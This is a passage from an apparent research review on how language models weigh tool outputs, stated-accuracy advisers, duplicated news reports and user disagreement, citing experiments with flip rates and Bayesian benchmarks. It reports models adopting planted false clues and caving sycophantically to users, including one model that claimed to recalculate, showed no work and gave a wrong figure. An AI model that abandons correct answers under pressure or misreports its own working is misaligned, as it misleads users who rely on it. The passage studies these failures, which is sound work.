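No shuffle reached the observed rate, but matching on difficulty alone reproduces about two-thirds of it, leaving an excess of five or six percentage points. The tool may not have caused even that excess. Regression to the mean links how high a case started to how far it moved. Shuffling breaks that link, so the shuffled data contain less regression to the mean than the real data do.

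Another check in the paper comes closer to ruling it out. The researchers replaced the reading taken just before the tool call with the model's average probability in separate runs without tools, so a lucky reading could no longer put a case in the first group. Harmful flips were still 6.4 to 10.2 percentage points more common where the prior was stronger. This comparison also includes cases where the model was wrong beforehand.

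The readings are another reason for doubt. The model answered just over half of the questions correctly when it finished its work, but in most cases it gave the correct option almost no probability just before a tool call. When the model is forced to choose a letter partway through a solution, that letter may often be only a guess. If so, the model had never settled on some of the confident answers that a tool appeared to overturn.

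Deference to the tool does not explain every error. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the tool output with the final answer in 5,725 runs that used tools and ended in a wrong answer. GPT-5 judged that the output supported the wrong answer in 36.6 per cent of these runs, contradicted it in 34.3 per cent, and was irrelevant in 27.1 per cent. These labels are rough, since they matched the majority view of human annotators on only 72 of 100 runs, but they suggest that about a third of the errors occurred even though the tool output contradicted the answer.

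Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, focus on errors of that kind. In one case, a model reasons without code that the squared distance from the origin to a curve is 18. Its code then returns the correct value, 17, but the model still answers 18. The study tested four models trained to use code on four sets of mathematics problems, and in every combination at least 15 per cent of errors came from ignoring a correct tool result. When a model's reasoning and the tool disagreed and its final answer was wrong, the model had followed its own reasoning more than half the time.

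### One clue in four frames

Researchers cannot separate the effect of a tool result's content from the effect of the authority of its frame by observing ordinary tool use. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the wording identical and changed only the frame.

They started from questions on which Qwen3-Coder-30B had given a strong correct answer and lost it after a tool call. There were 600 of these among 18,448 questions, and the researchers selected 375. For each one, annotators found the misleading information in the failed run and rewrote it as a false clue of one or two sentences. The clue had to be plausible, point to one particular wrong option and make no mention of tools. The researchers then put it into four prompts:

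- as a second thought, after the words "Your earlier reasoning may have overlooked the following clue"
- as a tool result, after "An external tool now reports"
- as plain context, after "Additional reference information"
- as a tool result with a caution that external tools can hallucinate or return wrong numbers

Each model replied with a single letter. The researchers excluded items on which the model failed a check without the clue, leaving about 100 items for Qwen3-Coder-30B, 163 for Qwen3.5-9B and about 260 for a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped.

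| Frame | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3.5-9B | Nemotron 30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second thought | 78.6 | 85.0 | 44.1 | 69.2 |
| Tool result | 77.0 | 20.5 | about 52 | 49.8 |
| Plain context | 63.7 | 41.9 | 26.8 | 44.1 |
| Tool result with caution | 37.4 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.1 |

The same false clue flipped none of Qwen3.5-9B's answers in one frame and 85 per cent in another, so the frame clearly matters. But the order in the last column does not hold across models. Nemotron flipped most often when the clue came from a tool, while Qwen3-Coder responded almost equally to a tool result and a second thought. Qwen3.5-9B flipped twice as often for plain context as for a tool result, so mentioning a tool made the clue less persuasive in that model. Only the cautioned tool result had the same rank in all three models, with the fewest flips.

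An appendix reports a matched control for Qwen3-Coder, in which the frames appear without the clue. The tool wording flipped 2.0 per cent of answers, plain context 5.9 per cent, the second thought 9.8 per cent, and the tool wording with a caution 7.2 per cent. The clue therefore causes most of the flips. With the clue, the second thought flipped slightly more of this model's answers than the tool result did, but subtracting the flips that occur without the clue leaves 75 percentage points for the tool result and 69 for the second thought. With about 100 items, chance could easily produce that difference.

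The second-thought wording also differs from the others in what it asserts. "Additional reference information" leaves open whether the clue bears on the answer, while a remark about overlooked clues suggests that the model has made a mistake that the clue will reveal. A reader who trusted the prompt's author would have some reason to respond more to the remark about overlooked clues. The 9.8 per cent in the control shows that this suggestion alone can change a few answers, but its main effect may be to indicate how the model should use the clue.

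The researchers chose questions on which Qwen3-Coder had already flipped, and they based the clues on the information that had accompanied those flips. Both choices raise the rates, so the rates don't estimate how often a false tool result would mislead a model in ordinary use. The four frames can still be compared, because the choices affect them all equally. The experiment also tests only how models respond to false information. A tool call can lead to a wrong answer in other ways, as in the binomial example, where Python's output was correct but the model misapplied it.

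### Hearsay, authority and a dog

Other experiments that vary the frame also find effects, though usually smaller ones. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used sentences that ought to change a reader's mind. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang introduced each new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and asked models for a probability before and after reading it. Across 15 combinations of model and set-up, the sentences moved the probability in the expected direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. In 13 of the 15, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points larger with the "learned" wording. This difference is not a fault in itself, because it is sensible to give hearsay less weight. However, in some set-ups hearsay also made models move in the wrong direction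 more often, which the source's unreliability cannot justify.

Some wordings persuade models even though they carry no information about reliability. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it accepted the false statement and also rejected the true one. Averaged over 18 open models, appeals to an authority worked better than most wordings, and "My brother believes" worked worse. But commands beginning "Remember that" and speaking to the model as if to a small child were also among the most persuasive. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were harder to persuade.

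Guo and colleagues found that the source of a hint can matter much less than the question itself. A hint credited to a professor moved the models more than the same hint credited to a friend, but "my friend" and "my dog" had nearly the same effect. The friend and dog hints also moved largely the same answers, with shifts that correlated at 0.78 to 0.89 across 800 pairs of question and suggested option per model. Guo and colleagues also placed hints in a mock web page and added a warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the shift by one to two units of log-odds but left it well above zero. Warnings likewise weakened misleading suggestions without removing their effect in two of the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

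Kawada and Kellis found that crediting evidence to a tool both pushes the model further toward the suggested answer and makes it give less weight to its own prior.

### What a tool frame contains

Whether a tool's authority causes such effects is less clear, because a real tool result differs from ordinary text in several ways. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. In the experiment, Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of a named item or abstain. The codes were arbitrary, so the model had no initial answer to abandon, and the experiment measures only whether it adopted a false code from its context.

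The model adopted the false code in none of 22 trials when the code appeared in one of the assistant's own earlier messages, and in 14 of 24 when it appeared in a tool result. A repeat four days later gave 0 of 24 for the assistant message and 7 of 24 for the tool result, which confirms the difference but also shows that the rate is unstable. Taken alone, these two runs could suggest that Claude trusts tools over ordinary text.

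Bronder then made the comparison fairer. The first message told the model to expect two records, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text, and to inspect both. The false code appeared in only one of them. The model adopted it in 57 of 60 trials when it came as a tool result and in all 60 when it came as text, so the tool format was not needed. In the first two runs, the model may have adopted the code more often from the tool result because the task told it to retrieve a record, and the tool result looked like that record while the assistant's remark did not.

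Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty because they present the tool result as an ordinary sentence in the prompt rather than a specially formatted message. Their four frames still differ in how clearly they mark the clue as relevant to the task. A fifth frame could have separated relevance from authority, for instance by introducing the clue as something to consider without attributing it to anyone.

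Bronder's experiment also suggests that a caution can make a model reject correct information. In one version, extra fields marked the tool result as unchecked. The model adopted the false code about as often as before, in 15 of 24 trials, but it used a correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. Zhao and colleagues tested their caution only with false clues, so their 19.1 per cent does not account for correct tool results that the same wording might lead a model to reject. Giving the model a way to check the code worked far better. In a separate run, Bronder added a second tool that looked up the true code, and the model used it and answered correctly in all 144 trials.

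### Choosing between answers with and without tools

Zhao and colleagues propose a method, CASE, that chooses between the model's answers with and without tools instead of changing the frame. It starts with one run of each kind. At the end of each run, it uses the probabilities of all the options to compute a certainty score, which is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if the options are equally likely. It takes the answer from the more certain run. If the two runs disagree, or agree only weakly, CASE can collect further runs and add up the certainty scores for each answer.

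With one run of each kind, choosing at random between conflicting answers gives the average of the two runs' accuracies. CASE improved on that in all three models, from 53.6 to 57.3 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, from 66.0 to 68.5 for Nemotron and from 44.0 to 46.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. It also beat by 3.8 points overall an existing method based on the model's own estimate of whether it is right, though the two tied on GPQA Diamond. With eight runs of each kind, CASE's advantage over a majority vote shrank to between 1.4 and 1.8 points.

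The gains are modest partly because both answers are often wrong. When the first two runs disagreed, both were wrong in 42 to 45 per cent of cases. When one of them was right, CASE chose it between 59 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Certainty is an imperfect guide because models can be just as certain of wrong answers. When tool output was contradictory or irrelevant, the model gave its final answer a probability of at least 0.8 in 98.2 per cent of the runs that ended wrong.

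Xu and colleagues also use confidence, but to make models rely on tools more. Their method measures how confidently the model wrote its code. It tells the model to accept the code's result if confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise to use the result to reconsider its earlier reasoning. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. But a model can confidently write code that answers the wrong question, and it will then be wrong if it accepts the result. The instruction also would not have helped with the binomial coefficient, where Python's numbers were right but the model matched them to the wrong option.

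## Advice and evidence whose proper weight can be calculated

The tool experiments gave no figure for the reliability of their false clues, so nobody can calculate how much weight a careful reader should have given them. This makes it hard to call a flip an error. Some experiments include the reliability of the new information in the prompt, so the correct response can be calculated.

Suppose a question has two options and a model is 80 per cent confident in one of them. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time chooses the other. The model's odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of its own answer. Bayes' rule multiplies them by the chance of this advice if the model is right (30 per cent) and divides by its chance if the model is wrong (70 per cent):

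revised odds = 4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of 63 per cent, so the model's confidence should fall by 17 points and its answer should stay the same. If the adviser had agreed, the odds would have risen to 9.3 to 1, or 90 per cent. On the log-odds scale, agreement adds 0.85 and disagreement subtracts the same amount, whatever the model's confidence. The authority-weight formula averages the two opinions, so the shift it produces depends on the model's confidence.

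When a question has two options, a model should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. This assumes that the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and that the adviser is no more likely to err on the questions the model gets wrong.

### An adviser of stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of case on Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked for the latitude of a city and offered two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model chose correctly about three-quarters of the time. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two option letters, rescaled to match its accuracy as closely as possible.

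A second prompt repeated the question and described another language model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. This adviser was fictional, and the researchers set its answer to the opposite of the model's first answer, the same answer, or "xx". They also varied whether the prompt showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". They tested each of the 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations.

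When both answers were "xx", the model learned nothing new about the question. Kumaran and colleagues use this case as their baseline, because any change of answer comes from random sampling or the different wording of the second prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. The baseline figure of 12 per cent follows from the other numbers in its column.

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
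|---|---|---|
| Opposite option | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| "xx" | about 12 | 0 |
| Same option | near 0 | 0 |
| Average | 32.5 | 13.1 |

These rates count every change, whether the first answer was right or wrong. The opposing adviser always contradicted the model's first answer, so following it would turn every correct answer into a wrong one. Nothing in the model's input showed this, so the fair standard is what a reader who believed the stated accuracy should do.

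Under the switching rule above, a model that is right three-quarters of the time and whose confidence matches its accuracy should give way to the opposing adviser in roughly half of these cases. A rate of 85 per cent is far too high, and 39 per cent is somewhat too low.

The excess is easiest to see with weak advisers. Kumaran and colleagues found, for three levels of adviser accuracy, the confidence at which Gemma switched answers half the time when its first answer was hidden. All figures are percentages.

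| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is correct | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 77 |
| 60 | 60 | 92 |
| 70 | 70 | 96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence. Gemma gave such an adviser the weight due to one who is right 77 per cent of the time. In the worked case, where Gemma is 80 per cent confident in its answer and the adviser is 70 per cent accurate, Gemma would usually switch although it should keep its answer.

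The researchers also compared each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the worked case, a fall that large would take the model's confidence from 80 to 37 per cent and flip its answer. Agreeing advice moved confidence only 1.10 times as far as it should have. The results were similar for the larger Gemma 3 27B (3.40 and 1.26) and for GPT-4o (2.44 and 1.08).

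Part of that contrast arises because confidence cannot exceed 100 per cent. A model that is 80 per cent confident can gain at most 20 points, and the correct gain when an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy agrees is about 10, so the ratio of actual to correct gain cannot exceed about 2 in that case. But Gemma's average ratio for agreement was well below that limit, which suggests that it overweights disagreement more than agreement. Kumaran and colleagues argue that simple deference cannot explain this, because a deferential model should overweight both.

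The prompt's statement that the adviser's "answer has a 70% chance of being correct" may also have contributed. A reader could take 70 per cent as the final probability, with everything else already considered. If the adviser disagreed, confidence in the model's own answer should then fall to 30 per cent, and switching would be right whenever the adviser was more accurate than chance. This reading would justify much of the apparent overreaction. But it fits the results for agreeing advice badly, because it would lower a confidence of 80 per cent to 70, whereas agreement made Gemma more confident on average.

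### The model's own first answer

A model's earlier answer to a question is not new evidence, so showing the model that answer should have no effect. When Gemma received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right on average if its first answer was hidden, but 21 points too high if the answer was visible.

This bias can hide the overreaction to opposing advice. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low with that answer hidden and 9 points too high with it shown. For Gemma 3 27B, confidence was 34 points too low with the answer hidden but less than 1 point too high with it shown, because the two errors almost cancelled. An experimenter who always left the first answer in the conversation, as ordinary chat software does, would conclude that Gemma 3 27B weighs opposing advice correctly on average.

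Unlike Gemma, GPT-4o switched under opposing advice almost as often with its answer shown (83.8 per cent of cases) as with it hidden (87.9 per cent). On these questions, which the researchers had made harder for it, GPT-4o changed 35.2 per cent of its answers when both answers were "xx". Showing the first answer cut that to 0.7 per cent. Seeing its own answer removed nearly all of GPT-4o's random variation but did little to stop it switching under opposing advice. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was closer to Gemma, switching under opposing advice in 81.8 per cent of cases with its answer hidden and 36.2 per cent with it shown.

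Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always answered correctly, and in some runs they displayed the wrong number as its first answer. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these planted answers, compared with 8.8 per cent of its own. It evidently processed the question again, although it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

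In another check, the prompt attributed the initial answer to a different language model. Showing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it, with changes in 31.3 per cent of cases when it was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was shown. The researchers conclude that models are biased towards keeping an answer only if it is their own. However, this prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made Gemma more likely to disregard that model's answer.

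*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports more mixed results. In its experiment, the correct answer appeared in the conversation before the wrong advice, either as the model's own earlier message or as a quotation from another participant. The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers.

| Before the advice | Wrong answer advised | Wrong answer advised, with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
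| Nothing | 27.6 | 40.2 |
| Correct answer, as the model's own | 8.4 | 30.9 |
| Correct answer, quoted from another participant | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Correct reasoning and answer, as the model's own | 1.9 | 20.5 |
| Correct reasoning and answer, quoted from another participant | 1.0 | 16.1 |

Another participant's answer protected the model against advice without an argument almost as well as the model's own answer did. Authorship made a clear difference only when the earlier message was a bare answer and the advice included a false argument. When the earlier message also gave the correct reasoning, quoting it from another participant worked at least as well as presenting it as the model's own. An unrelated filler paragraph in the model's own name barely helped against advice without an argument (24.4 per cent), so the protection comes from the content of the earlier message. The results do not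 directly contradict the finding about Gemma, since Kumaran and colleagues showed it a bare answer that was sometimes wrong, but they count against the general claim that only a model's own answer has this effect.

People tend to give advice too little weight, the opposite of Gemma's error when its answer is hidden. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 46 participants gave advice less weight than they should have under a Bayesian model, even when the adviser was more accurate than they were. Because people remember their own first answer, it is fairer to compare them with a model that can see its answer. In that condition, Gemma 3 12B was also slightly too resistant to advice.

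### The same document several times

Advice in ordinary use rarely comes with an accuracy figure. A system that searches the web before answering may find several documents that contradict the answer the model would otherwise give, and their combined weight depends on whether they are independent. Ten articles that repeat one press release contain little more evidence than the press release itself.

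In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and about nine web passages for each. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade gave models only documents that opposed their initial answer, adding them one at a time, and compared the effect of distinct documents with that of paraphrases of a single document.

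The study defines a flip threshold as the smallest number of opposing documents that changes the answer, averaged over only the questions on which the answer changed within ten documents.

| Model | Answers flipped, distinct (%) | Flip threshold, distinct | Answers flipped, paraphrased (%) | Flip threshold, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 1.52 | 76.5 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7 | 1.44 | 75.6 | 2.24 |
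| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9 | 1.27 | 69.8 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 1.34 | 73.7 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers in every model but had a higher threshold. A high threshold can suggest weak evidence, but it can also mean that the evidence flipped additional answers late in the sequence. Those late flips raise the threshold, which is an average, even if the other answers flip just as fast. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, they would account for the higher threshold if the additional answers flipped at about the sixth document on average. The threshold is therefore a sound basis for ranking two kinds of evidence only when the flip rate is reported with it.

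Naphade concludes that models respond to repetition as if it were agreement among sources. However, the dataset averages only four or five documents on each side of a question. Distinct documents would usually run out long before ten, whereas a language model can write as many paraphrases as needed. The higher flip rate for paraphrases may therefore partly reflect more chances to flip the answer. A fair comparison would stop both sequences at the same length on each question. With only one or two documents, distinct documents flipped more of Llama 3.1 70B's answers than paraphrases did.

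The questions also lack a settled answer, so none of these flips counts as harmful. A reader with a weak opinion might reasonably change it after two good articles. The design does determine how much weight an extra paraphrase deserves, which should be close to zero for a reader who recognises it as a paraphrase. However, the models were not told where the documents came from, and similar wording could also come from independent reports of the same facts.

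### When the source is stated

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, supplied that missing information. They found that repetition of this kind is common: in a sample of 200,000 news articles, 18.9 per cent had a near-copy from another outlet. They then wrote 80 false claims about invented people, which no model could check against its own knowledge. Given only the claims, the four models they tested accepted almost none. The researchers then added one or more news reports of the claim, each from a different invented outlet, and in some runs a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted as true.

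| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

A model told that three reports are copies of one wire story should give the same answer as it would after one report. This holds even though nobody can calculate the right level of belief after one report, because the reliability of an invented outlet is unknown. Llama and phi4 accepted far more claims after three copies than after one report, and a note saying that the three were the same wire story made no significant difference.

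Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Both the number of copies and the number of outlets mattered for phi4, which accepted 62 per cent of claims when there was one outlet.

Metales and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that follows information about sources most consistently, but it also overcorrected. It accepted 64 per cent of the claims after one report and none after three copies of one story, when the rate should have stayed near 64 per cent. Part of this drop comes from forcing a choice between "true" and "false". When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11 per cent of claims after one report and answered "unsure" to the rest. With three copies and the note, it answered "unsure" to all of them, which is close to the correct response.

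Knowing the answer reduced the effect of copies but did not remove it. For false claims about facts that a model could know, three copies raised acceptance from 7 to 24 per cent in phi4 and from 6 to 16 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these changes are ordinary harmful flips, in which the model goes from correctly rejecting a claim to wrongly accepting it.

### Reports whose overlap is known

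Many reports are neither verbatim copies nor fully independent. For example, two journalists may interview the same witness and each make their own mistakes in writing down the account. The second article adds some evidence, but less than an article based on another witness would. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) presents a task in which the exact weight of such reports can be calculated from the prompt.

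A hidden fact is either 0 or 1, and the prompt gives its initial probability as 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Two sources each produce three reports about it. Each report has a 65 per cent chance of being right, but reports from the same source can share errors. The researchers varied this dependence from 0, where the errors are independent, to 1, where a source's three reports are effectively copies. The prompt states all these quantities and explains how the reports arise, and the model must give the probability that the hidden fact is 1.

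When three reports from one source agree, their combined weight shrinks as the reports become more dependent on one another. The table gives this weight in units of one independent report. The third column shows the probability after applying the weight to an initial 50 per cent, with no second source. The last column shows the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the reports, estimated from its answers.

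| Dependence | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Correct probability (%) | Weight assigned by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86.5 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65.0 | 2.91 |

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, and counted three copies almost as three independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 and 2,975 of 2,976 cases, respectively. They also passed a direct test of repetition. When the researchers replaced one report with a new report from the same source, both models changed their answers by the exact amount. Replacing it with a verbatim copy or a paraphrase gave practically identical answers.

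GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error from Haiku. In more than half of its answers, it repeated the initial probability from the prompt. Doing so would protect it from misleading advice, but it led to the largest errors of the four closed models when the reports were independent.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this by telling models to use only the earliest report from each source. They scored each answer by its squared distance from the exact probability. The instruction cut Haiku's error from 0.031 to 0.001 when the three reports were copies, but raised the error from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent, because it made the model discard good evidence.

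For Opus and Sol, the same instruction raised the error from almost zero to 0.044 when the reports were independent. Both models followed it exactly, so a prompt written to prevent one mistake caused another in models that had been weighing the evidence correctly. A vaguer note, which said that copies add nothing but other reports from the same source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it corrected much less of Haiku's error.

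### Models, tasks or prompts

Opus and Sol gave near-perfect answers, whereas Gemma overreacted to an adviser. Differences between models explain part of this contrast. Opus, Sol, Haiku and Luna all received identical prompts containing every number they needed, but only Opus and Sol used the numbers correctly. Gemma 3 27B was tested in both studies and overreacted in both, and exact figures in the prompt did not correct this. In the advice experiment, it moved 3.4 times too far when the adviser disagreed with it. In the task by Shao and colleagues, it gave three fully dependent reports a weight of 5.5 instead of 1.

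Whether a model writes out its working also matters, and this is hard to separate from the choice of model. Opus and Sol reasoned at a low setting before answering, while Haiku and Luna had their built-in reasoning turned off. Gemma 3 27B was told to show no reasoning. When Shao and colleagues gave Haiku the same instruction, its average reply shrank from 189 to 15 tokens, and its near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The second run took place later, but the lost working probably explains most of a change that large.

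Models that reason before answering can still weigh advice badly. When the reasoning model o1-preview received opposing advice and its first answer was hidden, it switched in 81.8 per cent of cases. It answered 78 per cent of those questions correctly, so if its confidence matched its accuracy, it should have switched in roughly half. However, Kumaran and colleagues could not check its confidence because they could not obtain its probabilities, and the model dates from 2024.

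The most important difference between the tasks may be where the initial probability comes from. Shao and colleagues state it in the prompt, so a model can solve the whole problem by arithmetic. The latitude task doesn't provide it, so the model has to judge how confident it is in its own answer. It could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still switch too often if it underestimated its own reliability.

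In another run, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words and withheld several of the figures. Opus and Sol then came within 0.001 of the original exact probability in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, respectively, compared with all 998 before. Most of these misses are not reasoning errors, since nobody could calculate that probability without the missing figures. Both models still gave less weight to agreeing reports as dependence rose. At a dependence of 0.3, for example, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86, compared with the correct 1.70.

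The best current explanation is that stronger models with room to reason can weigh evidence almost perfectly when the prompt contains the numbers, and reasonably well when it describes them in words. We don't yet know whether they can weigh advice against their own uncertain knowledge, because neither study gave Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol the latitude task. A useful experiment would run that task with and without the model's initial confidence written into the prompt. If the overreaction disappeared when the confidence was included, the problem would be the model's access to its own confidence, not how it combines that confidence with advice.

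## Disagreement from a user or another agent

The prompts in the advice experiments stated how accurate the adviser was, but people who disagree with a chatbot rarely say how reliable they are. They write "Are you sure?" or "I think it's B", and the model has to infer how much weight to give the remark. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it adopts a user's view whether or not the view is right, and they usually measure this with a single flip rate.

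*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, October 2026) examines what goes into such a rate, using about 760,000 replies from eleven models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the models ran with little or no reasoning.

### Deleting the user's line

Each test replays a short conversation that contains a question, the model's earlier answer, one line from the user, and a request for a final answer. The matched control is identical except that the user's line is deleted. The effect of a line is the flip rate with the line minus the flip rate in the control.

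Subtracting the control rate can make a large difference. On some of the study's longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers in the control, where nobody had disagreed.

Most of the tests use 240 short moral stories, and the model judges whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The stories come with consensus verdicts, but the researchers do not treat those as the truth, so they count a flip only as a change in the model's verdict. The user's lines are mainly opinions and challenges. Opinions assert the opposite verdict with varying confidence, as in "I'm certain this was wrong". Challenges object without naming a verdict, as in "Are you sure?" or "I don't think your answer is right". Two insults, such as "Your answer is so stupid", count as challenges.

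The control removes a sentence without replacing it with a neutral one, so it cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of any extra sentence. The weakest lines, the insults and "Are you sure?", partly help separate the two. They moved answers by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 13 for the opinions, so an extra line from the user has little effect in itself.

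### Opinions and challenges

When only two verdicts are possible, a user who rejects one implies the other. An opinion and a challenge therefore carry much the same information, yet some models respond very differently to them. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a fairly confident opinion and of the mild challenge "I don't think your answer is right".

| Model | Opinion | Challenge |
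|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Rankings of ten models had an average correlation of 0.82 between two user opinions, 0.88 between two polite challenges, and −0.01 between an opinion and a challenge. A benchmark that uses only "Are you sure?" may therefore rank models quite differently from one in which the user argues for an answer.

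The interval around that last figure, from −0.06 to 0.21, accounts for the choice of stories but not the choice of models, so another ten models could show a stronger relationship. The results also depend on how the challenges are worded. Sonnet 5's result differed by 20 points under an earlier version of the mild challenge, and the models' rankings under the two versions were only moderately similar (0.61, compared with 0.93 for two versions of the opinion). When Huang and Zhang paraphrased every line and used 80 new stories, the models still ranked differently under opinions than under challenges, though the contrast was smaller. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between opinions and challenges than for any one model's position.

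A more confident user was sometimes less persuasive. Haiku 4.5 moved by 35.6 points when the user leaned towards the opposite verdict, but by 10.8 points when the user was certain of it.

Two of the strongest models hardly moved. Claude Opus 5 shifted by no more than 0.2 points under any of the three opposing opinions. GPT-6 Astra changed its usual verdict twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?". Astra always reasons before answering, but Opus 5 ran without reasoning, so a model can keep its verdict without reasoning first.

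### Answers the model is sure of

The researchers measured how settled each model was by having it judge every story 21 times. Disagreement had by far the most effect on stories where those verdicts were divided, meaning at least 4 of the 21 differed from the majority. Averaged over ten models, the fairly confident opinion moved answers about 40 points more on divided stories than on unanimous ones. For Sonnet 5, the effect on ten divided stories was 92 points.

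Sonnet 5 still moved by 17.5 points on the stories where all 21 verdicts agreed. In one of them, the narrator pours water on an open wound to remove bacteria. Sonnet 5 always called this acceptable and did so again in the control, but it switched to "wrong" after the user wrote "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong."

A model that gives the same verdict 21 times may still be uncertain. If it had a 13 per cent chance of giving the other verdict each time, it would produce such a run about one time in twenty. But the control has the same hidden uncertainty, so subtracting the control's flips removes those that would happen without any disagreement.

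Between 175 and 223 of the 240 stories were unanimous, depending on the model. Opinions had smaller effects on these stories, but there were enough of them to contribute 53 to 61 per cent of the total movement in the three models that opinions moved most. An overall score therefore depends heavily on how many easy questions a test contains, and it understates the effect of a user's disagreement on questions that are difficult for the model.

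### Corrections and surrenders

The study also uses arithmetic problems, because their definite answers make it possible to score flips as right or wrong. Each problem gives a program that repeatedly changes two counters, and the task is to determine whether the first counter ends above or below a given threshold. The user always contradicts the model's earlier answer, so the user is right whenever the model was wrong.

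For each problem, the researchers replayed both correct and wrong answers that the model had given. They then subtracted the effect of disagreement on the correct answers from its effect on the wrong ones. A model that gave in to disagreement equally often in both cases would score zero.

A model tends to return to its usual answer whatever the user says. This makes its wrong answers look easy to correct on problems it usually gets right, and its correct answers look fragile on problems it usually gets wrong. The study therefore averages the differences for the two groups of problems. For Sonnet 4.6 under the fairly confident opinion, these were 60.7 and 41.4 points, which average 51.1, so disagreement mostly corrected this model.

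Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15 per cent of control replies and in 70 to 91 per cent of replies to four of the six polite opinions and challenges. Between 85 and 94 per cent of the replies with new calculations ended with the correct answer, which suggests that the user's objection had largely the same effect as a request to check the answer.

Haiku 4.5 scored −16.5 points on the same measure, so it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. It gave in to the fairly confident opinion 98 per cent of the time when it showed no new work. In one case, it had correctly answered that the counter ended below 93.5. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating carefully, showed no calculation, and stated that the counter was 94. The true value was 87. A single flip rate would combine Haiku's changes from correct to wrong answers with Sonnet's corrections of wrong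 ones.

A model can be less likely to abandon an answer when its earlier message shows the derivation. On 21 problems, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a complete, correct derivation. Wrong advice then made the model abandon the answer 4 to 6 percentage points more often than in the control, compared with 17 to 32 points when the earlier message contained only the final value and verdict. But a derivation with one corrupted step also reduced corrections of the resulting wrong answer by 29 to 41 points when the user challenged it, so resistance to disagreement does not show that an answer is correct.

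### Repeating the challenge

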